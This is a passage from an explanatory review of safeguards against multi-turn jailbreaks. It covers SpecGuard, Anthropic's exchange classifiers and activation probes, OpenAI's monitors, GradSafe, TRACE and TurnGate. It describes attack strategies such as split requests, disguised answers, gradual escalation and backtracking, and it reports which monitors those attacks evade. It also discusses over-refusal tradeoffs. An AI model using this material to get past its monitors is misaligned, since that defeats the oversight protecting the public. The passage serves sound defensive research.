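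SpecGuard caught far more attacks than any other system, but the comparison favoured it because the four guard models judged each turn separately. On the English set, SpecGuard wrongly flagged about 175 of 1,634 harmless conversations, many more than any of the others.

Comparing versions of SpecGuard gives a better estimate of what the cross-turn rules add, since every version received the same facts. Adding the six cross-turn rules to the four same-turn rules raised F1 from 0.975 to 0.981 on the Chinese set, from 0.899 to 0.942 on the English set and from 0.877 to 0.939 on SafeMTData. Across the three sets, the cross-turn rules caught 381 more attacks and wrongly flagged 20 more harmless conversations.

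The four same-turn rules alone still beat every other guard model, whose best F1 was 0.759. Most of SpecGuard's lead must therefore come from something other than the cross-turn rules, probably the way it defines and extracts facts. (The same-turn version isn't completely without history, because rule 2 uses a history proposition.)

Some of the other published figures are less reliable. WildGuard's recall and false-positive rate on SafeMTData imply a ROC AUC of at least 0.53, but Li and colleagues report 0.444. GuardReasoner's figures are inconsistent in the same way, so the AUC values were probably calculated from different scores than the ones used to raise alarms.

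Li and colleagues also list SpecGuard's F1 on SafeMTData, 0.939, beside SafeDream's published 0.904, but warn that the test conditions differed. Those conditions could affect the scores substantially, since BingoGuard's F1 on the same benchmark is 0.638 in Yan and colleagues' results and 0.101 in Li and colleagues'.

### Exact logic, uncertain facts

Li and colleagues prove that each automaton reaches its alarm state exactly when its formula is true. They acknowledge that the proof takes the extracted facts as given and does not cover errors in extracting them. They don't publish an accuracy figure for any of the 15 propositions, so the only test of the matchers is how well the whole system detects attacks.

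Small errors can add up when a rule depends on several facts. Rule 1 requires four facts to be true and a fifth, the refusal, to be false. If SpecGuard got each one right 95% of the time, and the errors were independent, it would get all five right in 0.95⁵ ≈ 77% of cases. Overlapping rules give it more chances to catch an attack, but also more chances to raise a false alarm.

The test results show signs of this problem. SpecGuard used the same rules in both languages, but its false-positive rate was almost four times as high in English, so the difference must come from the matchers or the conversations. On SafeMTData, it could flag an attack only if it detected detailed help in at least one reply. It flagged 90.7% of the attacks, so either the model helped in nearly all of them or the matchers misclassified ordinary explanations as harmful help.

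Separating facts from logic may still be a good idea. Alamdari, Klassen and McIlraith (2026), in *Formal Methods Meet LLMs*, tested a similar approach on logs of AI agents making deliveries, cooking and doing science experiments in simulated environments. A language model identified the facts at each step, and temporal logic checked their order. Small models used this way outperformed the largest models judging the logs without temporal logic. Giving the judges the correct facts didn't reliably help, which suggests they had trouble with the order of events.

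But the answer key came from the same logic applied to perfect facts, so only mistakes in the facts could lower the new method's score. It is also much easier to tell whether an agent has delivered a package than whether a user has a harmful objective. Rules for AI agents can avoid much of this difficulty when they apply to tool calls, as in *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (2025), because the software already has the name and inputs of each tool the agent called. In a chat, the guardrail has to infer the facts from the wording.

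The history propositions are the hardest to get right because they have to connect distant turns. The first user in the explosives example never states a harmful aim, so his vague request at turn 5 may not refer to any earlier objective. If the model answered it with a specific method, rule 2 could still match, but only if SpecGuard had already marked the conversation as harmful. Under Li and colleagues' published mapping, it can do so based on a match with a topic such as terrorism or weapons. This might catch the first user, but it could also flag a quarry engineer who gets a specific answer to a routine question.

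The benchmarks barely test these long connections because their conversations average just under five turns. F1 was no lower in conversations of five or more turns than in those of three or four, but this doesn't show whether SpecGuard can track an objective across thirty turns.

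## How does a live service check replies in the context of the conversation?

Researchers tested most of the detectors described so far on stored conversations, but a company that runs a chatbot has to check each reply while the model is still writing it, for everyone who uses the service, without adding much delay or cost. Anthropic has published a detailed account of how it does this for Claude. It trains its Constitutional Classifiers on artificial examples generated from a "constitution," a set of plain-language rules about what Claude should and shouldn't help with. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four versions of the system and what happened when Anthropic paid people to try to break each one.

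### Why separate checks miss combined harm

The version that Sharma and colleagues at Anthropic released in 2025 used one classifier to read the user's prompt and another to read the model's reply without the prompt. Anthropic's *Next-generation Constitutional Classifiers* reports that this version reduced the share of jailbreaks that worked from 86% to 4.4% and raised compute costs by 23.7%.

Further testing exposed two weaknesses. Some attackers split a harmful request into pieces and scattered them through harmless material, so the prompt classifier had little to flag until the model reassembled them. Others got the model to disguise its answer, sometimes in terms that only someone who had read the prompt would understand.

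A filter that reads a reply without the earlier conversation lacks information that better training can't supply. The reply "the second one" is harmless if the user asked which of two paints dries faster, but harmful if the user asked which of two bomb designs would work.

More generally, let x be everything the model has read and y its reply. Two separate checks score x and y, and the service blocks the exchange if either score, f(x) or g(y), is too high. Suppose x and y are harmful together, but x could also have led to a harmless reply and y could have answered a harmless prompt. To stop the harmful pair, the service would have to block every exchange containing x or every exchange containing y, including the harmless ones. A single classifier e(x, y) scores x and y together, so it can flag only the harmful pair.

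Disguising a request makes the model's answers less accurate, because the model also has to do the decoding and encoding. Cunningham and colleagues tested this effect by giving Claude Opus 4 a set of graduate-level science questions. It answered 74.2% correctly in the normal format, but only 32.3% and 49% under two of the attackers' disguises. The gap between the disguises is worrying because it suggests that someone could find a third that reduces accuracy even less.

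### Scoring the reply as the model writes it

An exchange classifier judges the model's reply together with the input that led to it. It starts by scoring the conversation up to the user's latest message. As the model writes, the classifier adds each new batch of tokens and scores the whole text again:

e(x), e(x, y_1:b), e(x, y_1:2b), ...

Here b is the batch size and y_1:2b is the first 2b tokens of the reply. If any score crosses the threshold, the service cuts the reply off.

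Caching keeps the computation for these checks manageable. Suppose a conversation has 2,000 tokens and the reply has 500, and the classifier runs once before the reply starts and again after every 50 tokens (an invented batch size). If it started from scratch each time, it would process 24,750 tokens over 11 checks. If it reuses its stored calculations, it processes each token once, for a total of 2,500.

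In the explosives example, the first user's fifth message only asks for more detail on the last answer. An exchange classifier could let that vague message through and still stop the reply once practical instructions began to appear. The user would keep whatever had already reached the screen, so the score has to rise before the useful part appears. SpecGuard avoids this by holding back the entire reply until it has finished checking, but the user then waits longer to see anything.

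Cunningham and colleagues found that their existing prompt classifier also worked well on exchanges, so they used it without further training.

### How often attackers broke the exchange classifier

Anthropic recruited attackers through a bounty programme, with top prizes of $25,000 to $35,000. It asked them for a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that works on most questions in a field. The eight target questions were all about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapons, and language models graded the answers against lists of key details. An attack counted as a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the questions, with each answer scoring at least half as much as an unguarded model's.

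Attackers found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in the older pair of classifiers across 695,000 queries, or 0.0187 per thousand. They found 2 in the exchange classifier across 226,000 queries, or 0.0089 per thousand. The exchange classifier needed about 50% more compute.

Four of the attacks on the older pair got the model to answer all eight questions, after an average of 27 hours of work by the attackers' estimates. Only one attack on the exchange classifier did the same, and it took 100 hours.

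The comparison is based on 15 vulnerabilities. If the two systems had been equally hard to break, and the vulnerabilities had been randomly distributed across the 921,000 queries, the exchange classifier would have had two or fewer about a quarter of the time. The real uncertainty is probably greater, because one person can send thousands of related queries while developing a single attack.

The systems also protected different models, Claude Sonnet 3.7 for the older pair and Claude Opus 4 for the exchange classifier. Cunningham and colleagues don't expect this to matter much, because Sharma and colleagues found that robustness depends mainly on the classifier.

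A more serious problem may be that the older system checked replies with a smaller model. The exchange classifier was both larger and able to see the prompt, and Cunningham and colleagues didn't test these two advantages separately. They also don't separate single-turn attacks from multi-turn ones. The results are therefore decent evidence that the new design is better, but they don't show how well it follows a slow escalation.

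### A cheap check before the expensive one

Most conversations have nothing to do with weapons, so running a large classifier on every batch of every reply wastes computation. Anthropic therefore added a smaller classifier that screens all traffic and passes anything suspicious to the large one, an arrangement called a cascade. The smaller classifier never blocks anything itself, so it can raise many false alarms without users noticing.

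About 10% of traffic went on to the large classifier. The screener used about a third as much compute per exchange, so screening 100 exchanges took as much compute as about 33 checks by the large classifier, which then checked about 10 of those exchanges. Screening therefore made up about 33/43, or 77%, of the total compute, the figure Cunningham and colleagues report.

The system refused only 0.036% of production queries, so the large classifier blocked roughly one in 280 of the exchanges it received. The cascade used 5.4 times less compute than the original exchange classifier. More than half of that improvement came from updating the large classifier rather than from screening, since the updated version used three times less compute than the original even when it ran alone.

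An attack can get through a cascade by evading either of the two classifiers. If the screener forwards 98% of attacks to the large classifier, which recognises 95% of those, the system catches 0.98 × 0.95, or about 93%, of attacks. Anthropic set the screener's threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of attacks from its internal tests, but a new kind of attack may not resemble them.

In the bounty programme, attackers found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries. That is 0.0088 per thousand queries, almost exactly the rate for the exchange classifier alone. No attack got the model to answer all eight questions in as much detail as an unguarded model would.

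By then Anthropic had replaced four of the questions, given attackers the old questions and their marking schemes, and shifted the rewards towards universal jailbreaks. These changes may have made the attackers more effective, so the safeguards could have improved even though the rates were similar.

Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that experts working outside the bounty programme found universal jailbreaks of the cascade, using automated tools and substantial effort. A bounty programme's failure to find a universal jailbreak is therefore weak evidence that none exists.

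### How the activation probe works

For the final version, Anthropic replaced the small screening classifier with an activation probe. Claude already computes activations for every token it reads or writes, so the probe only has to take a weighted sum of them:

z_t = W · ψ_t + b

The list ψ_t contains the activations from every layer of the model at token t. Training sets the weights W and the constant b. The function σ, which also appears in DeepContext's equations, turns the score z_t into a probability of harm. A score of 0 corresponds to a 50% probability.

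For a model with 46 layers and 4,096 activations in each, this takes about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A language model with 4 billion parameters, which is small by current standards, needs about 8 billion operations per token, or about 21,000 times as many.

A single token can get a high score by chance, so during training the probe averages its last M scores:

z̄_t = (z_t + z_(t-1) + ... + z_(t-M+1)) / M

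Cunningham and colleagues set M to 16. Suppose one token scores 8 and the 15 before it each score -2. The average of the 16 scores is -1.375, which corresponds to a 20% probability of harm, whereas the last token's score alone would have given more than 99.9%.

In live use, the probe switches to an exponential moving average, which requires storing only one number. The average gradually reduces the weight of old scores, like the running score in the explosives example, but over tokens instead of turns. Sixteen tokens is often less than a sentence, so this averaging can't preserve evidence from earlier turns. The probe can get that evidence only from the activations, which the model computes from the whole conversation.

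### Training a probe with labels for whole exchanges

The training labels apply to entire exchanges, but the probe has to give a score at every token. Suppose two conversations have the same harmless opening and only one later becomes harmful. An ordinary loss, the penalty that training tries to reduce, would push the probe's score towards 50% throughout the opening, because half the examples that start this way are labelled harmful.

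Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving more weight to positions where the probe's score is high:

L = Σ w_t × BCE(label, σ(z̄_t))

w_t = exp(z̄_t/τ) / Σ_s exp(z̄_s/τ)

BCE stands for binary cross-entropy. If p is the probe's estimated probability of harm, the penalty is -ln p for a harmful exchange and -ln(1 - p) for a harmless one. Cunningham and colleagues set τ to 1. A smaller value concentrates the loss on the highest scores.

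For example, if an exchange has three positions with averaged scores of -3, -3 and 3, the weights are about 0.0025, 0.0025 and 0.995. The table shows the loss for each possible label.

| True label | Loss with equal weights | Loss with the probe's weights |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful | 2.05 | 0.06 |
| Harmless | 1.05 | 3.03 |

The weighted loss is close to zero if the exchange is harmful, even though the probe scored the first two positions as harmless, but the single high score produces a large loss if the exchange is harmless. This weighting suits a live service, where one alarm is enough to stop the reply.

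In the first user's conversation about explosives, a probe trained this way could score the opening turns as harmless with little penalty, which is probably correct for general chemistry and mining history. But the same loss also adds little penalty for detecting an attack late, as long as the probe eventually produces a high score.

Cunningham and colleagues tested a probe on Claude Sonnet 4 with about 7,000 exchanges from attackers whose work they had not used to train the probe. About 1.4% of attacks succeeded, nearly matching the rate for a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. But the probe flagged harmless scientific questions more often than the classifier did, although both refused 0.1% of general chat.

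Averaging the two scores worked better than using either alone. It also worked better than combining two external classifiers, probably because the probe and the external classifier make less similar mistakes than two external classifiers do. Cunningham and colleagues chose the best weights using the test data, which slightly inflates the result, but equal weights did nearly as well. They also cut the exchanges to 20,000 tokens, so the test doesn't cover very long conversations.

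### The production system

In the production system, the probe screens every exchange and sends suspicious ones to a classifier based on Claude Haiku 4.5. The final score for those exchanges combines both:

z_final = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The external classifier can therefore override the probe. A probe score of 1 and a classifier score of -3 give a combined score of -0.8, which corresponds to a 31% probability of harm.

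From 1 December 2025 to 1 January 2026, Anthropic tested the system on Claude Sonnet 4.5 traffic in a shadow deployment, in which a new system processes live traffic alongside the existing one. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the full system flagged 0.05% of queries. The full system needed about 40 times less compute than the first exchange classifier. Anthropic estimates that it would add roughly 1% to the compute needed to run Claude Opus 4.

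Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on this version and made about 198,000 attempts. They found one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, but no universal jailbreak that answered all eight questions with half the detail of an unguarded model's answers.

| Version | Protected model | High-risk vulnerabilities | Rate per thousand queries | Relative compute | Production queries refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
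| Separate prompt and reply classifiers | Claude Sonnet 3.7 | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.0187 | 100% | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | Claude Opus 4 | 2 in 226,000 | 0.0089 | 150% | 0.038% |
| Cascade | Claude Opus 4 | 5 in 569,000 | 0.0088 | 27.8% | 0.036% |
| Probe and external classifier | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 1 in 198,000 | 0.0051 | 3.5% | 0.050% |

The final drop in the vulnerability rate, from 0.0088 to 0.0051, is too small to interpret. If the last two versions were equally robust, the production system would show at most one vulnerability about half the time by chance.

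The case for exchange classification is stronger if we pool the three versions that use it. Together they had 8 high-risk vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the separate classifiers. If the vulnerabilities were spread randomly across all the queries, exchange classification would do at least this well only 4% to 5% of the time. This calculation ignores the changes to the protected models, questions and rewards, so it's suggestive at best.

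The saving in compute is much clearer than the gain in robustness. The size of the drop in refusals depends on the baseline. Anthropic describes the final system's refusal rate of 0.05% as an 87% drop from the original system's 0.38%. But the rebuilt version of the original design, shown in the table, refused 0.073% of production queries, and the drop from that rate is about 32%. Both intermediate versions refused less than the final one.

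Anthropic describes 0.05% as the refusal rate on harmless queries, but Cunningham and colleagues define it as the share of all production queries that were refused, so some of those refusals may have been correct.

Good classifiers can't protect a service if the software around them fails. During development and testing, Cunningham and colleagues found that infrastructure bugs could work as jailbreaks. They recommend testing the system end to end and having people attack it repeatedly, because a team that relies only on artificial tests may tune its classifiers to those tests.

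Anthropic trained and tested all of these classifiers for CBRN weapons, so the results don't automatically carry over to conventional explosives. An explosives version would need its own rules, training examples and thresholds.

A probe for explosives would probably also need little compute, since a weighted sum takes the same amount whatever the subject. The refusal rate might be higher, because people have many ordinary reasons to ask about explosives, including quarrying, demolition, fireworks and fiction.

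### OpenAI's layered monitors

OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (September 2026) describes a similar cascade for two areas: biological and chemical weapons, and cyberattacks. Fast classifiers, some of which read the model's activations, first check whether a conversation concerns either area. If any classifier raises a flag, a safety reasoner (a language model similar to gpt-oss-safeguard) compares the reply with a written list of threats and blocks it if the risk is high.

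Anthropic's lightweight first check screens for signs of a jailbreak, while OpenAI's screens for particular subjects. Screening by subject may work better against slow attacks, because even an innocent-looking question about dangerous chemistry is still about chemistry and would probably reach the safety reasoner. But many ordinary questions from scientists would reach it too, which would take more compute. An attacker who disguises the subject might also avoid the safety reasoner.

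For higher-risk uses, OpenAI has another set of activation classifiers that can interrupt a reply. If the activations suggest that the model is about to produce harmful content, the service pauses the text on the user's screen while a separate check examines it. The service then blocks the reply or lets it continue, so a false alarm may only delay the reply briefly. OpenAI trains these classifiers separately for each model because activation patterns differ.

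OpenAI doesn't specify how many earlier turns the two-tier monitor reads, but says it has expanded the context available to its monitors for users it considers a high cyber risk. Accounts that reach certain risk thresholds may get a deeper automated or manual review, and OpenAI can restrict or ban them.

The history available to a safeguard can depend on the developer's interface. For example, OpenAI has a separate monitor for misbehaviour by the model itself. It checks even stateless requests, which have no lasting conversation identifier, but it can't join them into a complete history or pause the conversation automatically.

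The published tests are hard to compare with Anthropic's. SecureBio, a non-profit that studies biological risks, tested a version of GPT-6 Astra with safeguards on. It refused 82.9% of the requests that SecureBio thought it should refuse and allowed 95.3% of the harmless ones. The figures for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol were 66.2% and 99%. These results count both the model's refusals and the monitors' blocks, so they don't show how much the monitors contributed.

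Four private red-teaming organisations found no jailbreaks that met OpenAI's severity criteria, even though they could see which stage of the safeguards had blocked an attempt. OpenAI's own searches found new jailbreaks that got help developing software exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

Neither the SecureBio test nor the two-tier monitor is designed around conventional explosives. OpenAI's *Combatting adversarial distillation* describes updated safeguards for a newer model, GPT-6.2 Astra, so some details may have changed since September.

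### Testing an internal signal across several turns

Anthropic argues that attackers find it much harder to manipulate a model's internal activity than its final output. In *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?*, Sheta, Deuja and colleagues (2026) tested a different internal signal on multi-turn jailbreaks and found it fragile.

The signal is a gradient, a list of numbers showing how small changes to a model's parameters would affect a particular output. A detector called GradSafe adds a compliant opening, "Sure," after the user's text and calculates the gradient for that opening. Harmful requests tend to produce gradients that point in similar directions, so the score is

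S(x) = cos(g_x, g_unsafe)

where g_x is the gradient for the new text and g_unsafe is the average gradient for a set of known harmful prompts. GradSafe uses only the parameters that best separate harmful from harmless prompts.

GradSafe's developers built it to check single prompts. Sheta and colleagues applied it to a sliding window of user messages across each conversation and kept the highest score. They also tried scoring all the user's messages as one text. In every version, the detector checked only the user's messages, not the model's replies.

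The main test used Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from 2024. The attacks were the 537 conversations from the Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks dataset. For harmless conversations, Sheta and colleagues used two separate sets, one of 2,000 real chats from WildChat with a similar range of lengths and one of 183 artificial conversations written by Gemini 2.5 Pro.

With a window of three messages, the detector had a ROC AUC of 0.98 against the artificial conversations but 0.76 against the real ones. A threshold that flagged 8.7% of the artificial conversations flagged 90.9% of the real ones. Some of the real conversations contained jailbreak templates, so some of the flags were correct, but this probably explains only a small part of the increase.

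The next table shows the ROC AUC for distinguishing attacks from real chats at different window sizes. The Crescendo column covers 149 successful attacks by an automated method that escalates gradually. The last column covers the human attacks with Qwen2.5-7B instead of Llama.

| User messages scored together | Human attacks, Llama | Crescendo attacks, Llama | Human attacks, Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|
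| 1 | 0.810 | 0.502 | 0.561 |
| 2 | 0.787 | 0.365 | 0.564 |
| 3 | 0.761 | 0.305 | 0.573 |
| 7 | 0.736 | 0.301 | 0.555 |
| All | 0.738 | 0.316 | 0.591 |

For the human attacks on Llama, scoring one message at a time worked best. This was still not nearly good enough for a live service, because a threshold that flagged 10% of the real chats caught only 51% of the attacks. More history didn't help in long conversations either. In those with at least seven user messages, the AUC was 0.862 for single messages and 0.741 for the full set.

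Sheta and colleagues attribute this to dilution, in which harmless messages pull the combined gradient away from the harmful direction. Albrethsen and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why language models had trouble with full transcripts. But the results for Qwen don't fit this explanation, because the full set of messages worked best there, though only slightly better than guessing.

The Crescendo results are more troubling, because an AUC of 0.305 means that a successful attack usually got a lower score than an ordinary chat. Sheta and colleagues found that the attacker's messages were calm and formal, while the harmful content typically appeared in the model's replies. Llama Guard 3 did even worse with the same three-message window, with an AUC of 0.148, although its developers intended it to check replies too.

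These failures only indirectly support the case for exchange classifiers, because Sheta and colleagues didn't test a detector that also read the replies. They tried three other remedies, including subtracting the effect of earlier context and building a new reference direction from multi-turn attacks, but none beat the ordinary three-message window.

The study doesn't show that activation probes would fail in the same way. GradSafe compares each text with one fixed direction, while Anthropic's probe was trained on a large set of labelled exchanges and keeps scoring as the reply appears.

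The calibration problems are relevant to both, however. Sheta and colleagues chose a threshold using artificial conversations on Llama, and it flagged between 39% and 83% of real chats on Qwen, depending on the window. Anthropic's month of testing on real traffic and OpenAI's separate training for each model are sensible ways to avoid such errors. An operator would still need to test a probe on calm, gradual attacks like Crescendo's, because ordinary traffic probably contains too few of them to reveal a weakness.

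## Can the model itself track the conversation, and what should it do when suspicion rises?

A classifier or probe can stop a reply, but the protected model can also write a better one. If it detects that a conversation is leading toward harm, it can leave out the dangerous details, ask what the information is for, or refuse.

Miah, Anika and colleagues trained a model to assess the whole conversation before every reply, and described the method in *TRACE* in August 2026. The model writes its assessment in a fixed format, and the user sees only the answer that follows. It works in four steps:

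1. It lists any manipulation cues in the conversation and cites the turns that support them. There are 11 possible cues, including claims of authority, gradual escalation, task splitting and using an earlier refusal as leverage. A sensitive topic alone doesn't count.
2. It makes the best case for a harmless reading of the user's aim and the best case for a hostile one, then rates each from 1 to 10. An ambiguous conversation can get a middling score on both.
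3. It gives the conversation a risk score from 1 to 5.
4. It takes the action that goes with that score and writes the reply.

| Score | Conversation so far | Action |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No sign of harm | ALLOW |
| 2 | Sensitive topic, believable harmless purpose | ALLOW |
| 3 | Harmful direction, but a normal answer to this message would be harmless | CAUTION |
| 4 | Disguised request that a normal answer could satisfy only with harmful content | DECLINE |
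| 5 | Openly harmful | DECLINE |

Miah and colleagues borrowed the second step from intelligence analysis, where analysts compare rival explanations to avoid settling on the first one. A model that immediately decides to refuse may simply write a justification for that decision.

### CAUTION at turn 4

By turn 4 of the explosives example, the first user has moved from general chemistry to asking how people who handled mining explosives did their work.

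Under CAUTION, the model would still answer, without accusing him of anything. It could describe who did the job, how dangerous it was and how safety laws changed, but it would leave out working details that would help someone do the job today. At turn 5 he asks for practical detail that a normal answer couldn't provide without being harmful, so the score rises to 4 and the model declines.

CAUTION is debatable at turn 4, because a history student might ask the same four questions. TRACE's rules reserve a score of 3 for conversations where the harmful direction is already apparent, so 2 is probably the better score. But if the model chooses 3 by mistake, the student loses only a few details, which is less than they would lose from a mistaken refusal.

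### How Miah and colleagues trained the model

The training data came from 4,000 adversarial conversations, 2,400 harmless ones and 600 that were sensitive but harmless. Five automated attack methods produced the adversarial conversations. Miah and colleagues cut each conversation at every user message, so a six-turn conversation gave six examples. Claude Sonnet 4.5 wrote the assessments.

The first stage was supervised fine-tuning, in which Llama 3.1 8B learned to reproduce the replies in about 12,500 examples. Miah and colleagues replaced the original reply with a safe refusal when the correct action was DECLINE. They left all other replies unchanged, so a CAUTION example could contain more detail than the rules recommend.

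The second stage, reinforcement learning, had to correct that. The model wrote eight outputs for each of about 5,700 examples, and training favoured the ones that scored above the group's average:

A = 0.3(R_score − R̄_score) + 0.2(R_cues − R̄_cues) + 0.5(R_con − R̄_con)

A bar marks the average over the eight outputs. The three rewards work as follows:

- R_score is 1 for the correct risk score, −0.2 for a score one point too high, −0.4 for one point too low and −1 for a larger error. Underestimating costs more because missing an attack is more dangerous.
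- R_cues is (C − 0.5(M + H)) / N, with a minimum of −1, where C, M and H count the cues found, missed and invented, and N is the correct number. If there are two real cues and the model finds one, misses one and invents one, it gets 0. A separate rule covers conversations with no cues.
- R_con checks consistency. A fifth of it depends on whether the action matches the risk score, and the rest on whether a separate judge model finds the answer suitable for the *correct* action.

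When the correct action is CAUTION, a harmless answer on the topic earns up to 1 from the judge. A flat refusal gets −1, the same as a harmful answer, which should discourage the model from refusing whenever it is unsure.

R_score penalizes giving a 3 instead of a 4 as much as giving a 4 instead of a 5, although only the first mistake turns a refusal into an answer. The consistency reward partly corrects for this because the judge compares the answer with the correct action.

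### How well TRACE worked

Miah and colleagues tested the model with seven automated attacks on 120 harmful tasks they had kept out of training. Two were of types that TRACE's training data didn't include. The best of the six other defences was STAIR, a model trained to reason about the safety of individual prompts. The table gives average attack success rates.

| Attacks | No defence | STAIR | TRACE |
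|---|---|---|---|
| Five types used in training | 79.0% | 35.2% | 12.5% |
| Two new types | 64.6% | 22.1% | 19.6% |
| All seven | 74.9% | 31.4% | 14.5% |

Most of TRACE's lead over STAIR comes from familiar attacks. On new attacks, the lead shrinks to 2.5 percentage points, and on one of them the two defences differ by one task out of 120. TRACE still blocked most of the new attacks that had worked on the undefended model.

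The stronger argument for TRACE is that it achieved this without refusing much more often. On two sets of harmless prompts, it complied fully with an average of 93.3%, compared with 93.0% for the undefended model and 53.1% for STAIR. These were single prompts, so they don't test how TRACE treats someone like the novelist after ten turns. Its scores on mathematics and common-sense tests fell by less than two points.

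Supervised fine-tuning alone reduced the average attack success rate only to 29.0%, so reinforcement learning accounts for a large part of the protection. The same training also reduced the rate on Qwen3-8B from 77.0% to 13.8%.

During attacks, the model listed at least one cue on 4% of first turns and 85% of seventh turns. The refusal rate also rose, reaching 76% at turn 7. This fits the idea that listing cues helps the model detect escalation, but cues and refusals would also rise together if the model detected the attack first and then filled in the list.

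### Responses between answering and blocking

CAUTION resembles a method OpenAI introduced with GPT-5. Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues (2025), in *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions*, describe training that judges whether the reply is safe instead of whether the user seems malicious. The model can answer directly, give a general answer without operational detail, or refuse and suggest a safe alternative. Its reward is

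r = h × s

where h is helpfulness and s is safety, both between 0 and 1. A detailed answer with h = 0.9 and s = 0.5 earns 0.45, while a refusal with useful alternatives might have h = 0.6 and s = 1 and earn 0.60.

Under the older approach, a model's response could depend heavily on how the question was worded. OpenAI's o3 gave a detailed answer to one question about setting off fireworks, then refused a slightly different version that asked for the same information. GPT-5 declined to give the technical details and pointed the user to professional standards and manufacturers' documentation.

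OpenAI's policy still takes intent into account. If the user clearly states an intention to cause harm, the model should refuse to give even general information it could otherwise provide. Applying this rule requires the conversation history, because the user may state the intention at turn 1 and ask an ordinary-looking question at turn 8.

Partial answers can also be unsafe. *OpenSafeIntent* (2026), a benchmark of requests with both harmless and harmful uses, found that models' answers are sometimes unsafe even when they stay abstract, and that small rewordings can change how models behave. Several partial answers may also add up to a complete one.

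The model can also ask about the user's purpose. *Investigating and Alleviating Harm Amplification in LLM Interactions* (Guo, Xu and Ritter, 2026) presents TrajSafe, a separate monitor that reads the conversation and can send the protected model an instruction before the model replies. By default the monitor sends nothing, but it can tell the model to question the user about their purpose, limit the answer, steer towards a safer goal or refuse.

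Answering a question is little trouble for an honest user. The novelist could explain her scene and carry on. An attacker can lie, but the model can then compare later requests with the lie. TrajSafe often chose questions and diversions in hostile conversations, although Guo and colleagues tested it on simulated users, who may lie less convincingly than people.

The model should refuse once any useful answer would be harmful. TRACE instructs the model to suggest something useful in the same field if it can, and to avoid explaining the refusal in a way that reveals the missing details.

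Ending the conversation goes further. THRD, Ma and colleagues' guardrail, has nearly the same effect because after one refusal it refuses every later message. This stops an attacker from rewording the request in the same chat, but the attacker can open a new one, and an innocent user loses the rest of the conversation. Ending the conversation makes more sense after repeated attempts than after one suspicious message.

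Human reviewers can consider evidence that an automated system handles badly, but they usually can't read a conversation before the next reply is due. *SoK*, a 2026 survey of multi-turn jailbreaks, suggests that a monitor update its risk assessment as turns arrive and escalate the case when the evidence crosses a threshold the operator sets. The model could give limited answers in the meantime. Reviewing every CAUTION would expose many private conversations for little benefit, so the threshold for review should be higher than the threshold for a CAUTION.

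### TurnGate and the turn that completes the harm

Choosing a response still leaves the question of when to use it. Shen, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *One Turn Too Late*, define an ideal moment to block, which they call the closure turn. Let h_(t−1) be the conversation before turn t, q_t the user's new message and r_t the reply the model has drafted. For a harmful goal g, the closure turn is

t* = the smallest t for which Suff(h_(t−1), q_t, r_t; g) = 1

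Suff equals 1 if the information is enough for a capable person to achieve the goal, and 0 otherwise. If the conversation never reaches that point, t* is infinite. The closure turn depends on the replies as well as the questions, so a model that answers vaguely may never reach it.

TurnGate is a guard that checks each drafted reply before the user sees it and either passes or blocks it. It has no access to the user's goal, so it has to infer the danger from the conversation.

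To train it, Shen and colleagues started with 400 harmful and 400 harmless requests, split evenly between chemistry and cybersecurity. An automated attacker pursued each harmful request through a series of questions, backing up and trying another route when it got stuck. It stopped when an AI judge decided the answers were sufficient. A second model checked that they were sufficient at that turn but not one turn earlier. With 20 conversations per request, the dataset contains 8,000 harmful conversations and 8,000 harmless ones on similar subjects.

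The next table shows the results on conversations grown from requests that TurnGate hadn't trained on. The first three columns of figures cover attacks.

| Guard | Blocked at closure | Blocked early | Missed | Harmless conversations left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TurnGate | 41.4% | 40.9% | 17.7% | 83.4% |
| TurnGate before reinforcement learning | 34.3% | 27.8% | 37.9% | 84.0% |
| GPT-5.2, user's messages only | 29.2% | 29.6% | 41.2% | 64.8% |
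| GPT-5.2, messages and replies | 13.9% | 7.3% | 78.7% | 82.6% |
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 12.0% | 9.2% | 78.8% | 86.3% |

TurnGate stopped over 80% of the attacks in time, far more than the other guards, but only about half of those blocks came at the right turn. The rest came early. Shen and colleagues also publish a score that gives each early block credit for how close it came to the closure turn. The score implies that early blocks came, on average, about 46% of the way to that turn, which is before turn 3 in an attack that would have succeeded at turn 6. TurnGate may therefore detect a suspicious kind of conversation well before it can assess how complete the answers are.

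Reinforcement learning reduced missed attacks by about 20 percentage points. Early blocks rose by 13 points and correctly timed blocks by 7, so most of the improvement came from stopping attacks sooner than necessary.

GPT-5.2 missed more attacks when it could read the replies, but its instructions were also different. The version that saw only the user's requests had to judge whether they served a harmful goal together, while the version that also saw the replies had to judge whether the current exchange produced harmful content. The results are therefore weak evidence about whether reading replies helps, but they suggest that a guard with the full history needs to look for the goal the requests serve together.

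TurnGate was also much less reliable against an attacker who could return to an earlier point in the conversation and try something different. The automated attacker succeeded on 26% of requests when allowed the fewest attempts and on nearly 68% when allowed five times as many. Ending a conversation is therefore weak protection against an attacker who can go back.

### Too early or too late

Blocking too early may deny an innocent user a useful answer, but that user can explain and ask again, whereas a late block can't take back information an attacker already has.

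Waiting until exactly t* is risky, even though the earlier answers are judged insufficient to cause harm. Someone who already knows half the subject needs fewer answers, and someone with a good library may not need the last one. Shen and colleagues acknowledge that the closure turn can vary with the attacker's knowledge and the choice of judge. A guard that waits for the exact turn also has only one chance to identify it correctly.

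A partial answer makes it cheaper to act early. Suppose p is the probability that the next full answer would complete a harmful capability. Let the cost of that harm be 100, the cost of wrongly refusing an innocent user 10 and the cost of giving that user a partial answer 1. Suppose also that a partial answer carries 30% of the harm of a full one. These numbers are invented. The expected costs are

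Full answer: 100p

Partial answer: (1 − p) + 30p

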